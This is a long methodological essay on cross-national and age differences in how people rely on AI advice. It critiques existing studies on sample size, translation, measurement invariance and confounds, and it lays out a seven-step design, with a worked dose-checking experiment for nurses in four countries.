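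An average of about 25 managers per country is a small sample, but having only seven countries is a bigger problem. If each country has one tightness score, the study has only seven scores, however many managers it recruits. A correlation across seven countries has to be stronger than about 0.75 to reach statistical significance. The countries also differ in wealth, language and how widely their companies use AI, and any of these could happen to correlate with tightness.

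There is also some doubt about what tightness scores measure. Minkov, Akaliyski and colleagues, in *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness*, argue that the main measure probably reflects people's stereotypes about their own nation, that it overlaps with individualism and collectivism, and that people in different societies understand tightness differently. They also find that the measure is mostly only weakly related to what it should predict. If they are right, the managers' reliance on AI may have varied with a real difference between their countries that has been mislabelled as tightness.

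In the experiment by Chien and colleagues, unlike in the drone task, the machine made mistakes. Participants in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey looked for targets with the help of an automated aid, while the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the participants' workload. Initial trust differed between countries, but changes in reliability and workload had broadly similar effects in all three, with some variation in line with the researchers' cultural hypotheses. Findings about how people react to an unreliable system may therefore carry over to another country even if initial trust differs there.

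*Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* reports on 120 people from each of the same three countries, who used an automated route planner. They are probably the same participants as in the 2018 paper, which describes a task that was half target detection and half navigation, so the two papers should count as one sample. Chien, Lewis and Sycara acknowledge in the later paper that their college samples may have differed in computer skills or experience with automation for reasons unrelated to national culture.

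Reliance on AI may also differ between countries because the AI's writing style suits some cultures better than others. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited email drafts that an AI had written in either a "high-context" style, which leaves more for the reader to infer, or a more explicit "low-context" style. Japanese participants kept more of the draft when it was high-context, the style typical of Japan (a reliance score of 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.87). Americans kept nearly everything in both cases (0.94 and 0.95).

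The Japanese difference is small, and neither kind of draft was wrong. But most well-known chatbots come from American companies. If people in Japan followed one of them less often than Americans did, the reason might be that its replies sounded blunt. Changing how it writes might then close the gap without any change in people's values.

### Trust ratings and willingness to adopt

Surveys cover more countries than experiments do. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read 12 scenarios in which an algorithm made a recommendation, such as where to eat or whom to hire, and rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust it and to recommend it to others. Ratings were significantly lower in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom.

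These differences are small. The model's baseline rating was 29% of the maximum, compared with 25% for Japan, 26% for Britain and 27% for America. The baseline appears to belong to a single reference country, probably Armenia, since statistical software usually uses the first country alphabetically. If so, three countries differed from Armenia, but that doesn't mean the other 16 were alike, or that Japan differed from, say, Taiwan.

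The samples are also too uneven to rank the countries. The United States contributed 326 people and Turkey 13. The researchers recruited through social media and excluded about 41% of the original 3,260 participants because their answers were incomplete. The median participant was 19 in India and Indonesia but about 35 in Spain and Armenia. The researchers adjusted for age because older participants gave lower ratings, but this doesn't make the young Indian sample representative of India.

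It is hard to find a cultural variable that groups Japan with Britain and the United States. Hofstede's scores place Japan far above both on uncertainty avoidance, and on the religious argument Japan should be the exception among rich countries. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues point out that all three are highly industrialised. *WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a 2023 Ipsos poll of 31 countries, in which people were less willing to trust AI in countries with higher incomes and more education. Wealth and schooling are therefore alternative explanations to culture. They may also affect what people have in mind when they answer, because someone who lives a day's journey from a good doctor has more to gain from a medical algorithm than someone with a good doctor nearby.

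The quality of the human alternative also seems to matter for robo-advisers, automated services that give investment advice. Scimex's *Would you take financial advice from an AI?*, a press summary, describes an analysis of ING bank data on 11,000 people in 11 countries. People were more likely to say they would adopt a robo-adviser where they distrusted human advisers and feared being cheated, and less likely in places that value social interaction highly. Agrawal and colleagues, evidently citing the same research, instead give cultural attitudes to risk and uncertainty as the main cause. Both could be true, but 11 countries is a small sample for separating several cultural explanations.

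A preference for robo-advisers may reflect distrust of human brokers more than faith in machines. A saver whose cousin lost his pension to a dishonest broker has a good reason to try software, and would still have that reason if he moved to Denmark. The survey also asked only about signing up for a service, not about following its advice.

*Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* found that people with life-threatening heart disease in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had broadly similar attitudes to AI in medicine. In all three countries, they wanted to share in decisions with their doctors, and few supported handing decisions over to an algorithm. The three countries are fairly similar, so the result may not apply to patients in countries such as Nigeria or Vietnam.

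Even large studies can miss differences between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment that tested how making an AI more humanlike affected trust and engagement among 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each country had 400 participants, split among four versions of the AI, so the experiment could reliably detect an effect within one country only if the effect was at least 0.40 standard deviations, which is fairly large. It could reliably detect a difference between two countries only if their effects differed by at least about 0.57 standard deviations. An experiment of this size could therefore find an effect in Brazil and none in Germany even if Brazilians and Germans responded the same way.

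### Cooperation with machines in Japan and the United States

The best-known recent comparison of behaviour, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), is about exploiting machines. It compares 600 people in Japan, who played a game for small sums of money, with 604 people from an earlier American study. Each person played once, with either a human or an AI agent.

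Most participants played the Trust game. The first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates.

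| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

As the second row shows, American second players cooperated with a human more than twice as often as with an AI, although their partner had already trusted them in both cases. This gap was much smaller in Japan, and the difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = .006). People in Japan who had taken advantage of an AI also reported more guilt, at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

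This isn't evidence that Japanese people trust AI more, because the second player already knows what the AI has done and only has to decide how to treat it. The first player has to rely on the AI, and the results for first players were almost identical in the two countries (79% and 78%). Japanese second players treated the AI better than American ones did, even though fewer of them had expected it to cooperate (70% against 83%).

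Karpus and colleagues say they are interested in machines that someone else is using, such as another driver's automated car, and not in tools that help people reach their own goals. Medical advice belongs in the second category. A person who would feel guilty about cheating a robot has no obvious reason to believe what it says about her blood pressure, although she might find it harder to contradict a robot in person.

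The comparison also covers only two countries, and "culture" in the paper means country of residence. The Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and came from a different recruitment site than the Americans. Karpus and colleagues used the same instructions and similar payments, and controlled for age, gender and religiosity, so the difference between the two samples is fairly convincing. Its cause is less clear. It could come from Buddhist or Shinto ideas about objects, as some of the literature suggests, or from decades of television shows about friendly robots.

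### Wrong advice and the number of countries

Common claims about culture and AI are based on data from very different numbers of countries. The last column gives the weakest correlation across countries that would be statistically significant.

| Claim | What the study measured | Countries | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Japan exploit cooperative machines less than people in the US | Choices in games | 2 | Impossible to test |
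| Tighter cultures rely more on AI | Responses to written decisions | 7 | 0.75 |
| Distrust of human advisers makes people keener on robo-advice | Stated likelihood of adoption | 11 | 0.60 |
| People in richer, better-educated countries trust AI less | Survey answers | 31 | 0.36 |

The claim based on data from the most countries is about how wealth and education relate to attitudes towards AI. Studies of behaviour each covered two, three or seven countries, except for the one with the OECD sample, which combined many countries into one group.

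Hardly any of this research shows who is more easily misled. The drone task had no objectively best option, the games involved no advice, and the surveys covered hypothetical systems. Only the target-detection experiment clearly included a machine that made mistakes, and its participants were college students working with a much older kind of automation than a chatbot. None of these comparisons reports a harmful switch rate for each country, so a hospital group with clinics in Mumbai and Munich can't use them to decide where staff or patients need more protection from an AI system's errors.

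These studies also include few older adults. The average participant was 26 in the 20-country survey and 45 in the Japanese games. Any effect of age on how people respond to AI might vary from place to place, since a 75-year-old in Seoul has probably lived with more automation than one in rural Colombia.

There seems to be no published experiment that gives doctors in several countries the same wrong AI advice and records what they do. Recent work has looked at a related question, whether courts hold doctors liable when they follow or reject AI advice. In American experiments, lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether the same happens in legal systems where court-appointed experts decide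 liability.

That work suggests a mundane reason for national differences. Suppose doctors in one country follow a doubtful AI recommendation more often than doctors in another because their lawyers have advised them never to overrule the software without a written reason. A psychologist might wrongly attribute the difference to a cultural trait such as power distance, but it would disappear if the law changed or a doctor moved abroad.

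### Why one country is not enough

For *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) interviewed 200 adults on a large institutional campus in Bangalore in July 2024. The first 100 read pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache, and said which chatbot's advice they would accept. The two chatbots gave the same diagnosis, but one recommended treatment that followed clinical guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other recommended treatment that was wrong by clinical standards but that many Indian doctors prescribe: antibiotics for the cold, a drug to stop the diarrhoea and an injection for the headache.

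In at least two of the three cases, 54% of participants preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines. Many of their reasons seem to fit the cultural variables. Some wanted a chatbot as brief and decisive as their own doctor, and were suspicious of one that offered options. In the second half of the study, one participant asked, "How can we judge a doctor's advice?" A researcher looking for high power distance could easily interpret these responses as evidence of it.

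Raghunath and colleagues studied only Indian participants, so we don't know how many people in Western countries would choose the antibiotics. Patients anywhere may be dissatisfied when an appointment ends with advice to rest. The researchers describe their results as a departure from Western contexts, where they say that following guidelines makes advice seem more legitimate, but to establish this they would have needed Western participants to read the same conversations. Even the majority in the Indian sample is uncertain, since 54 people out of 100 isn't significantly different from half.

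The second half of the study also makes a fixed cultural preference look less likely. Another 100 people chose between the chatbot that departed from the guidelines and a new one that gave the guideline treatment with a short explanation. For the cold, it said that antibiotics are for bacterial infections. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. In the first group, only two people had mentioned that antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections, so many participants may not have known this. Culture could still matter, because the chatbot's explanation might have been more or less persuasive in another country, but again only a comparison could show that.

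The clearest difference in the study was by education, among people who worked on the same campus. Before the explanations were added, 64% of participants with a university degree preferred the guideline advice, compared with 28% of those who had not studied beyond school. Researchers who recruited only the campus's engineers would have concluded that Indians are sceptical of unnecessary antibiotics, the opposite of what they would have concluded from its drivers and kitchen staff alone. The Indian sample in the drone experiment was probably much closer to the engineers, since four out of five people in it had studied mathematics.

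## How to test for a cultural difference

If researchers compared the engineers on that Bangalore campus with bus drivers in Munich, they would probably find that the groups respond differently to medical advice, but they couldn't conclude that culture was the cause. A convincing test takes seven steps, most of them before participants see any advice. None of the country comparisons above seems to have taken all seven.

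### Step 1: Name the cultural variable and predict a direction

A testable prediction must specify a variable, an outcome and a direction, because "culture affects deference" is compatible with any result. For example, researchers might predict that nurses who readily accept unequal authority will abandon more right answers when an AI approved by their hospital's management contradicts them.

A prediction is stronger if it also covers cases where the effect should be weak or absent. If acceptance of authority is the cause, management's approval of the AI should matter a lot to nurses who accept authority and much less to nurses who like to argue with their superiors. Many things could produce a gap between two countries, but few would produce one only when management has approved the AI. Most cultural variables can explain a result in either direction, so researchers should register the prediction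 publicly before they collect data.

Researchers should also measure the cultural variable in each participant. National scores are averages, so a nurse from a very hierarchical country may be more willing to challenge a doctor than many nurses in Denmark. Individual scores also let researchers test the explanation in step 7.

### Step 2: Choose countries that separate the explanations

Comparing two countries can show that a difference exists but not what causes it, because any two countries also differ in wealth, law, schooling, language and much else. Recruiting more people in each country makes the estimate of the difference more precise but doesn't help identify its cause. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, warn that two-sample results have many possible explanations even when the measurements are sound, and they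 strongly encourage researchers to include more than two samples.

Suppose researchers suspect that power distance increases deference to AI, but worry that experience with AI might do the same. They could choose four countries.

| | AI common in hospitals | AI rare in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| High power distance | Country A | Country B |
| Low power distance | Country C | Country D |

If researchers tested only A and D, either variable could explain a difference. With all four countries, A should resemble B if power distance explains the difference, and C if experience with AI does. The countries should otherwise be as similar as possible in income and in how they train nurses. It also helps if A and B differ in language and religion, so that the effect of a shared language or religion isn't mistaken for an effect of power distance.

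Migrants offer a further check, because nurses who trained in B and now work in D have the same software and laws as their colleagues in D. If they still respond to advice as nurses in B do, software and law become less likely explanations. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who emigrate may never have been typical of their country.

### Step 3: Make the task equally hard everywhere

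People take more advice on harder questions, so if a task is harder in one country, the results can falsely suggest a cultural difference. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, identified this problem in the only earlier published experiment they knew of that compared advice-taking between countries. In that 2012 experiment, Mercier and colleagues asked students in France and Japan for dates such as the year of Marilyn Monroe's death. They expected the Japanese students to compromise more, by settling halfway between their own answer and the advice. The Japanese students did take more advice, but they did so by replacing their own answer with it.

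Schultze and Chen suggest a simpler explanation than collectivism, which is that the Japanese students may have followed the advice because they knew less about the subject. At least some of the questions drew on Western knowledge, and the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate. French students might well have adopted the advice too if they had been asked when a Japanese film star died.

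Schultze and Chen designed a task that requires no local knowledge. Participants play a meteorologist who estimates a region's annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements. The errors are random, so the best estimate is the average of the measurements. A colleague then gives an estimate based on other, equally precise measurements. Participants only need to understand averages, which people usually learn in secondary school, and they can't look up the answer. The best weight of advice is also known. It is one half if both people have the same number of measurements, and two thirds if the colleague has twice as many.

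Schultze and Chen first tried the task on 83 German students, using the rainfall of 72 Asian cities, and it produced the usual findings about advice. When the colleague had as many measurements as they did, the students gave the advice a weight of only 0.44. They relied more on better-informed advice, but gave a weight of 0.08 even to advice they knew was a pure guess.

For the comparison with China, the researchers replaced the city names with labels such as "Region 1" because Chinese students might have known more about the cities. Each student estimated the rainfall of 12 regions on paper. The student and the colleague each had either three or six measurements, and everyone saw the same figures and the same advice.

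| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 149 | 142 |
| Mean age | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| Mean weight of advice | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Most common response | Ignoring the advice | Averaging it with their own estimate |
| Change in weight when the colleague had six measurements, not three | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Change in weight when the student had six measurements, not three | −0.04 | +0.02 (not significant) |
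| Average distance of first estimates from the mean of the measurements | 38 | 39 |

Chinese students gave advice more weight than the other group did, with a rough 95% interval for the difference of 0.03 to 0.11. Both groups gave it less than the best average weight of 0.5, but the Chinese students came closer, so the difference doesn't mean that they were more gullible. However, they adjusted less to how much each side knew, which could hurt them if the advice were bad.

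The last row of the table shows that the Chinese students' first estimates were no closer to the mean of their measurements than the other students' were. They should have been closer if the Chinese students averaged more because they were better at arithmetic.

Schultze and Chen attribute the gap of 0.07 in the weight given to advice mainly to Chinese students averaging more often and ignoring advice less often. This is probably only part of the explanation. Averaging instead of ignoring the advice raises its weight by 0.5, so this change would have to occur in 14% of trials to produce the whole gap. The share of trials in which students either ignored the advice or adopted it completely would then have been 14 percentage points lower in China, but it was only two points lower (27% against 29%). Chinese students must also have adopted the advice completely more often, or moved further towards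 it when they moved only part of the way.

The study is a good model for equalising difficulty, but it can't show that collectivism caused the difference. The researchers didn't measure participants' collectivism, and the two groups also differed in age by five years. Germany scores higher than China on uncertainty avoidance, and Schultze and Chen note that ignoring a conflicting opinion may be a way to escape ambiguity. China scores higher on power distance, so its students may have tried harder for the experimenter, and averaging takes more effort than leaving an answer alone. The students also knew that the adviser was a computer simulation of a typical participant, so the result may not apply to an AI system with abilities of its own.

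The study also suggests why comparing separate experiments from different countries is unlikely to reveal a cultural difference. Average weights of advice in published German studies range from below 0.2 to almost 0.8, depending on the task and the adviser. A cultural gap of 0.07 would be very hard to detect among differences that large.

### Step 4: Translate and pilot the advice

In back-translation, one person translates a text, another translates it back, and researchers compare the result with the original. This catches errors such as a missing "not", but it can easily miss a stilted, literal translation. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) abandoned the method for this reason when they adapted a questionnaire on attitudes to AI for use in Poland. Instead, two people translated it independently, and the team then agreed on the best version. Researchers can use both methods, since they catch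 different mistakes. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Linguistically Compare Test Translations* also shows how to use software to compare the linguistic features of 13 translations.

Accurate translations may still differ in how sure they sound. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people fluent in English and Japanese, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and French. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, each with the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

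When the opening of the AI's answer expressed strong certainty, people relied on the AI 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They were also more willing to rely on an answer that began with a hedge in Japanese than in English. The same people took part in both languages, so differences between individuals can't explain the result. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a Japanese "I think" may convey less doubt. In a study with translated advice, Japanese nurses might follow an AI more often than British nurses just because the translated hedges conveyed less doubt.

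Researchers can have native speakers in each country rate how sure and how polite the advice sounds, then reword it until the ratings match. This helps, but it may not be enough, because native speakers had also rated the certainty of the phrases that Rathi and colleagues used. Researchers shouldn't adjust the wording until people in each country rely on it equally, because that would remove any real cultural difference along with differences caused by the wording. It is safer to leave out hedges and give a bare recommendation with the system's accuracy as a number, although people relied on bare answers slightly less in German and French than in English.

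Politeness is harder to control because a tone that seems neutral in one country may seem blunt in another. Researchers can measure the effect of style by writing the advice in two styles and using both in every country, as *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* did with its drafts.

Names and pictures can vary between countries, but the recommendation and the evidence for it should stay the same. Agrawal and colleagues gave their Indian and OECD participants different avatars and names to suit each setting.

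### Step 5: Give the same advice under a human label

The Chinese students gave more weight to a simulated colleague's advice than the German students did. If researchers had called that colleague an AI and included no human adviser, they might have concluded that Chinese people are especially trusting of AI.

As with comparisons between age groups, researchers need to tell some participants that the same advice came from a person, such as a pharmacist. If the gap between countries is just as large among those participants, it isn't specific to AI.

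The human adviser's standing may vary from place to place. Nurses in one hospital may phone the pharmacist every day, while those in another may never have met one. Researchers should therefore ask participants in advance how often they expect each adviser to be right. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that such expectations largely explained why people responded differently to AI and human advice.

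*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) points out that using identical advice has a drawback. Researchers must either deceive people about the source or select human advisers who happen to agree with the AI, and advisers selected this way aren't typical. For advice about medicines, researchers could use only mistakes that a pharmacist and an AI have both actually made. Both labels would then be true, but the results would apply only to mistakes that people and machines share, not to the odd ones that only a machine would make.

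### Step 6: Test measurement invariance

Questionnaires are needed to measure the cultural variable from step 1, and most studies also ask about trust. Researchers can compare the scores only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that the same score means the same thing in every group. The usual test treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

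The trait is what the researchers want to measure, such as trust in AI. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer from people whose trait level is zero, and the error is random variation.

Suppose nurses in two countries rate the statement "I would trust this system to check a dose" from 1 to 7. The two groups are equally trusting, with an average trait level of 1, and the loading is 0.8 in both countries. But the translated statement sounds milder in the second country, so nurses there agree with it more easily, and the intercept is 4.4 instead of 4.0.

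- First country: 4.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8
- Second country: 4.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.2

The second group seems more trusting by 0.4 points, but the whole difference comes from the intercept. Recruiting more nurses would only make the false difference more statistically significant.

Unequal loadings cause a different error. If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, a training course that raised trust equally in both would seem to work twice as well in the first.

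Researchers test for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Only whether the questionnaire has the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

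At each level, researchers set the relevant numbers to be equal across groups and check how much worse the model fits the data. Talik and colleagues did this with a four-item questionnaire on attitudes to AI in Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. When they made the intercepts equal, a fit index on which 1 is a perfect fit fell from 1.000 to 0.975. This drop of 0.025 exceeded the 0.010 they had decided to allow, so they concluded that researchers should avoid comparing the three countries' average attitudes.

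Poles scored 0.29 points higher than Britons on whether AI would improve their lives, but 0.36 points lower on whether they would use it in the future. A survey with only one of these questions could have ranked either country first, depending on which one it asked. The average over all four items was about 5.5 out of 10 in both countries.

This kind of failure seems to be common. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, every scale reached metric but not scalar invariance between Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. *GAAIS-J*, which validated a Japanese version of another AI attitude questionnaire, leaves comparisons across languages to future work. Comparing its Japanese scores with British ones therefore assumes that the intercepts match.

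Data can sometimes still be used after a failed test. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* compared domestic and international students at a Chinese university and found that one item had a clearly different intercept. That item asked about finding a satisfactory job in general, without mentioning AI. The model fit acceptably once that intercept was allowed to differ, which provides a limited basis for comparing the groups. Fischer and Karl also suggest dropping a faulty item or an unusual sample. If nothing works, they say, researchers can justifiably conclude that the groups shouldn't be compared.

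*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that this procedure is rarely appropriate for comparing societies, because it grew out of concerns about fairness when selecting individuals. It proposes checking instead whether a scale relates to other variables as theory predicts. Such checks are useful, but within a single country they wouldn't catch the error in the nurse example, because adding 0.4 to everyone's score doesn't change the scale's correlations with other variables.

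### Response styles

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with statements, some choose the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, it can look like a difference in attitude.

The invariance test can miss a habit of agreeing. If only one item in four has an intercept that is 0.4 too high, that item will stand out. But if people agree more readily with every item, all the intercepts rise together. When the loadings are equal, this looks exactly like a group with more trust, so the questionnaire passes the test and the error remains. Wording half of the items in the opposite direction, such as "I would worry if this system checked a dose", corrects for this. People who agree with everything will then raise their trust score on half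 of the items and lower it on the other half.

Schultze and Chen found no significant difference between German and Chinese students in how much advice raised their confidence, but they had to consider whether different response styles had hidden one. Earlier research had found that people in many Asian countries, though not Japan, give more extreme confidence ratings than Westerners, so one point on the scale might have meant different things to the two groups.

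Behavioural measures avoid some of these problems. A nurse who changes "safe" to "unsafe" has changed her answer, however she uses rating scales. But behaviour can also depend on how people see the experiment. Some participants may follow the advice out of politeness to the researcher who provided it, and a bonus payment may matter more in a poorer country. Rating scales can also affect behavioural results indirectly, when researchers use people's confidence ratings to estimate how often they would change their answers by chance. That estimate will be wrong for a country where people habitually give extreme ratings.

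### Step 7: Test the explanation and define "no difference"

If acceptance of authority explains a gap between countries, people who accept authority more should also defer more within each country. Suppose nurses in one country have a harmful switch rate 15 percentage points higher than nurses in another, and their average score on the authority questionnaire is one point higher. Within each country, the switch rate is 5 percentage points higher for every extra point on the questionnaire. Acceptance of authority accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points, and something else accounts for the other 10.

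This calculation requires scalar invariance. If a difference in intercepts made scores in the first country 0.4 points too high, the real difference in acceptance of authority would be 0.6 points, and it would account for only 3 of the 15 points. The result is also only a correlation, which could arise because nurses who accept authority are younger or less experienced. A cultural norm can also affect people who don't share it. If everybody on a ward follows the approved software because the head nurse expects it, individual values may not predict who follows it, even though the norm is strong.

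Researchers also need to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and conclude that two countries are practically the same only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one for each end of the range, each with a 5% risk of error.

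With this margin, an interval from −2 to 4 would show that any difference is too small to matter. An interval from −3 to 9 would be inconclusive. An interval from 1 to 4 would show a difference, but a negligible one.

The arithmetic check in the rainfall study shows why the margin has to be set first. German students' first estimates were about 1 unit closer to the mean of their measurements, with a 90% interval from roughly 5 units closer to 3 units further away. This result would have established that the groups were equally skilled under a margin of 5 units, but would have been inconclusive under a margin of 3. Schultze and Chen hadn't set a margin. The best basis for choosing one is the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision, such as whether a hospital pays for a second person to check doses.

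### A worked design for nurses in four countries

Suppose a hospital group plans to use the same dose-checking AI in countries A, B, C and D from step 2, and wants to know where nurses most need protection from the AI's mistakes. The researchers predict that nurses who accept authority more readily will abandon more of their own correct answers, especially if management has approved the AI.

Each nurse checks 24 prescriptions, all for invented drugs, and decides whether the amount a colleague has prepared for each is safe to give. As in the rainfall task, the page gives all the necessary information: the patient's weight, the recommended dose per kilogram, the maximum dose and the amount prepared. The researchers pilot the prescriptions in every country and keep those that about 80% of nurses in each country get right on their own.

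Nurses answer a question about each prescription, see advice and then answer again. Half of the advice is labelled as coming from an AI and half as coming from a pharmacist, and a third of each is wrong. The computer randomly assigns the labels and the wrong advice to prescriptions. Half of the nurses in each country also read that their hospital's management has approved the AI.

The countries will still differ in ways that have little to do with cultural values.

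| Difference | How the researchers deal with it |
|---|---|
| Training | They record each nurse's qualifications, experience with dose calculations and unaided accuracy |
| Liability | They ask a lawyer in each country about the rules, and ask each nurse who would be blamed if she followed wrong advice or overruled right advice |
| AI already in use | They choose two countries where it is common and two where it is rare, and ask each nurse how often she has used it in the past month |

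To test doctors, the researchers would need to replace the dose calculations with diagnoses, which would make training harder to equalise. They should use only cases that specialists in all four countries agree on, and recruit doctors who see such cases regularly.

The next table shows six patterns the nurses' results might follow, using invented harmful switch rates in per cent. A and B have high power distance, and A and C already use AI widely.

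| AI advice: A | B | C | D | Pharmacist's advice | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 in every country | Power distance, or something else that A and B share, increases deference to AI |
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 | The same as for AI in each country | Nurses in A and B defer more to any adviser |
| 40 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 25 in every country | Experience with AI increases deference to it |
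| 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 in every country | Something particular to A, such as its law, training or translation |
| 26 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 25 in every country, with all differences inside the margin | No difference large enough to matter |
| 33 | 24 | 30 | 22 | 27 in every country, with very wide intervals | The study was too small to tell |

The first pattern would be much better evidence for power distance if nurses' own authority scores also predicted deference within each country, and if management's approval had more effect on nurses with high scores. If neither were true, the researchers should look for something else that A and B have in common.

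The beneficial switch rate helps with the first four patterns. If both the beneficial and harmful switch rates are higher in the more deferential countries, a general warning about AI could cause as many errors among nurses there as it prevents. If only the harmful switch rate is higher, practice at dose calculations is more likely to help. Before drawing either conclusion, the researchers should check that unaided accuracy was similar in every country.

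In the fourth pattern, the answers to the questions about blame may explain why A stands out. If nurses in A expect punishment for overruling the AI and nurses elsewhere don't, the researchers could repeat the experiment in A and tell half the nurses that nobody will be disciplined for a reasonable decision to overrule it. If the rate falls to about 25% in that half, the hospital group should change its disciplinary rules in A before it pays for any training.

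## Separating overlapping causes and choosing a sample size

Researchers can randomly choose which of a hospital's nurses to promise that nobody will punish them for overruling an AI, but they can't randomly assign age, expertise or country. To study those traits, they have to compare people who already differ in them, and those people usually differ in several other ways too.

### Age, experience with AI and generation

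Older people use AI much less than younger people. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 31% of people under 30 used a chatbot every day, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more often outside the study also relied more on its advice. If using AI makes people defer to it more, older adults' lower use could hide an increase in deference caused by age itself.

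Statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of age and experience when the two go together in almost everyone sampled. In the moral-dilemma experiment by Tamura and colleagues, only nine people in each age group were exceptions, and those 18 provide most of the information about which of the two mattered.

Researchers could try to separate the effects of age and AI use by recruiting older adults who use AI daily and young adults who never do. Young non-users are easy to find, since about a third of Americans under 30 don't use chatbots. But only 7% of older adults are daily users, so researchers would have to contact about 4,700 to find 330, even if everyone agreed to take part. Those daily users would also be unusual for their age, perhaps better educated or more curious than their peers, and some young non-users may avoid chatbots on principle.

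A training session before the task is cheaper, and researchers can assign it at random. Half of each age group would spend an hour answering practice questions with the AI, seeing the right answer each time, while the other half would practise without it. If the age gap in harmful switch rates is smaller among people who trained with the AI, inexperience probably explains part of it. The AI should make its usual mistakes during practice, because a flawless one would teach people to follow it. If the gap is no smaller, inexperience could still be the cause, since an hour of practice is very different from two years of daily use.

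Recruitment can also create a false age effect. Tamura and colleagues originally recruited their older adults through a random sample of a residents' register, and their younger group, all university students, through campus notices and classroom announcements. The groups therefore differed in education as well as age, since only 34 of the 74 older adults had completed a four-year degree. Drawing both groups from the same register would have made their education more similar.

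Tamura and colleagues also suggest including middle-aged adults, which could show whether deference changes steadily with age or only late in life. Researchers should then analyse age as a number. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* warns that cutting a continuous variable into categories discards information and makes differences between groups harder to detect.

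Separating the effects of ageing from those of generation takes years. Suppose researchers test a group of 70-year-olds in 2026 and find a harmful switch rate of 30%. In 2031 the same people, now 75, have a rate of 38%. The increase could be due to ageing, or to the changes in AI and in how people use it over those five years. The share of Americans aged 65 and over who used chatbots rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, although the wording of the question changed slightly.

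The researchers should therefore also test a new group of 70-year-olds in 2031. If this group's rate is 36%, then probably 6 of the 8 points reflect changes since 2026 and the other 2 reflect ageing. This calculation assumes that people born in 1956 and 1961 are otherwise alike. No design can avoid such an assumption, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth.

### Seniority, age and skill

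Experienced doctors are usually older than junior ones, as in the aneurysm study. Clinicians who qualified late can help to separate age from experience. A 45-year-old in her first year of radiology training has the same experience as a 28-year-old in the same year, but is the same age as a colleague who has been reading scans for 15 years. However, few clinicians qualify late, and their earlier careers may have taught them something about when to trust a computer.

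If the question is about skill, it is better to measure skill directly. The test should use different cases from the main experiment, as Yu and colleagues did, so that lucky guesses don't count twice. It should also be long, because luck affects scores more on a short test. Suppose consultants get 80% of cases right on average and residents get 60%, and everyone takes a ten-case test. A consultant who scores seven was probably unlucky and a resident who scores seven was probably lucky, so the consultant is still likely to be the better reader. If the analysis compares people with the same score, some of the effect of skill will therefore look like an effect of seniority. Yu and colleagues corrected for this kind of measurement error, and a study with a short skill test should too.

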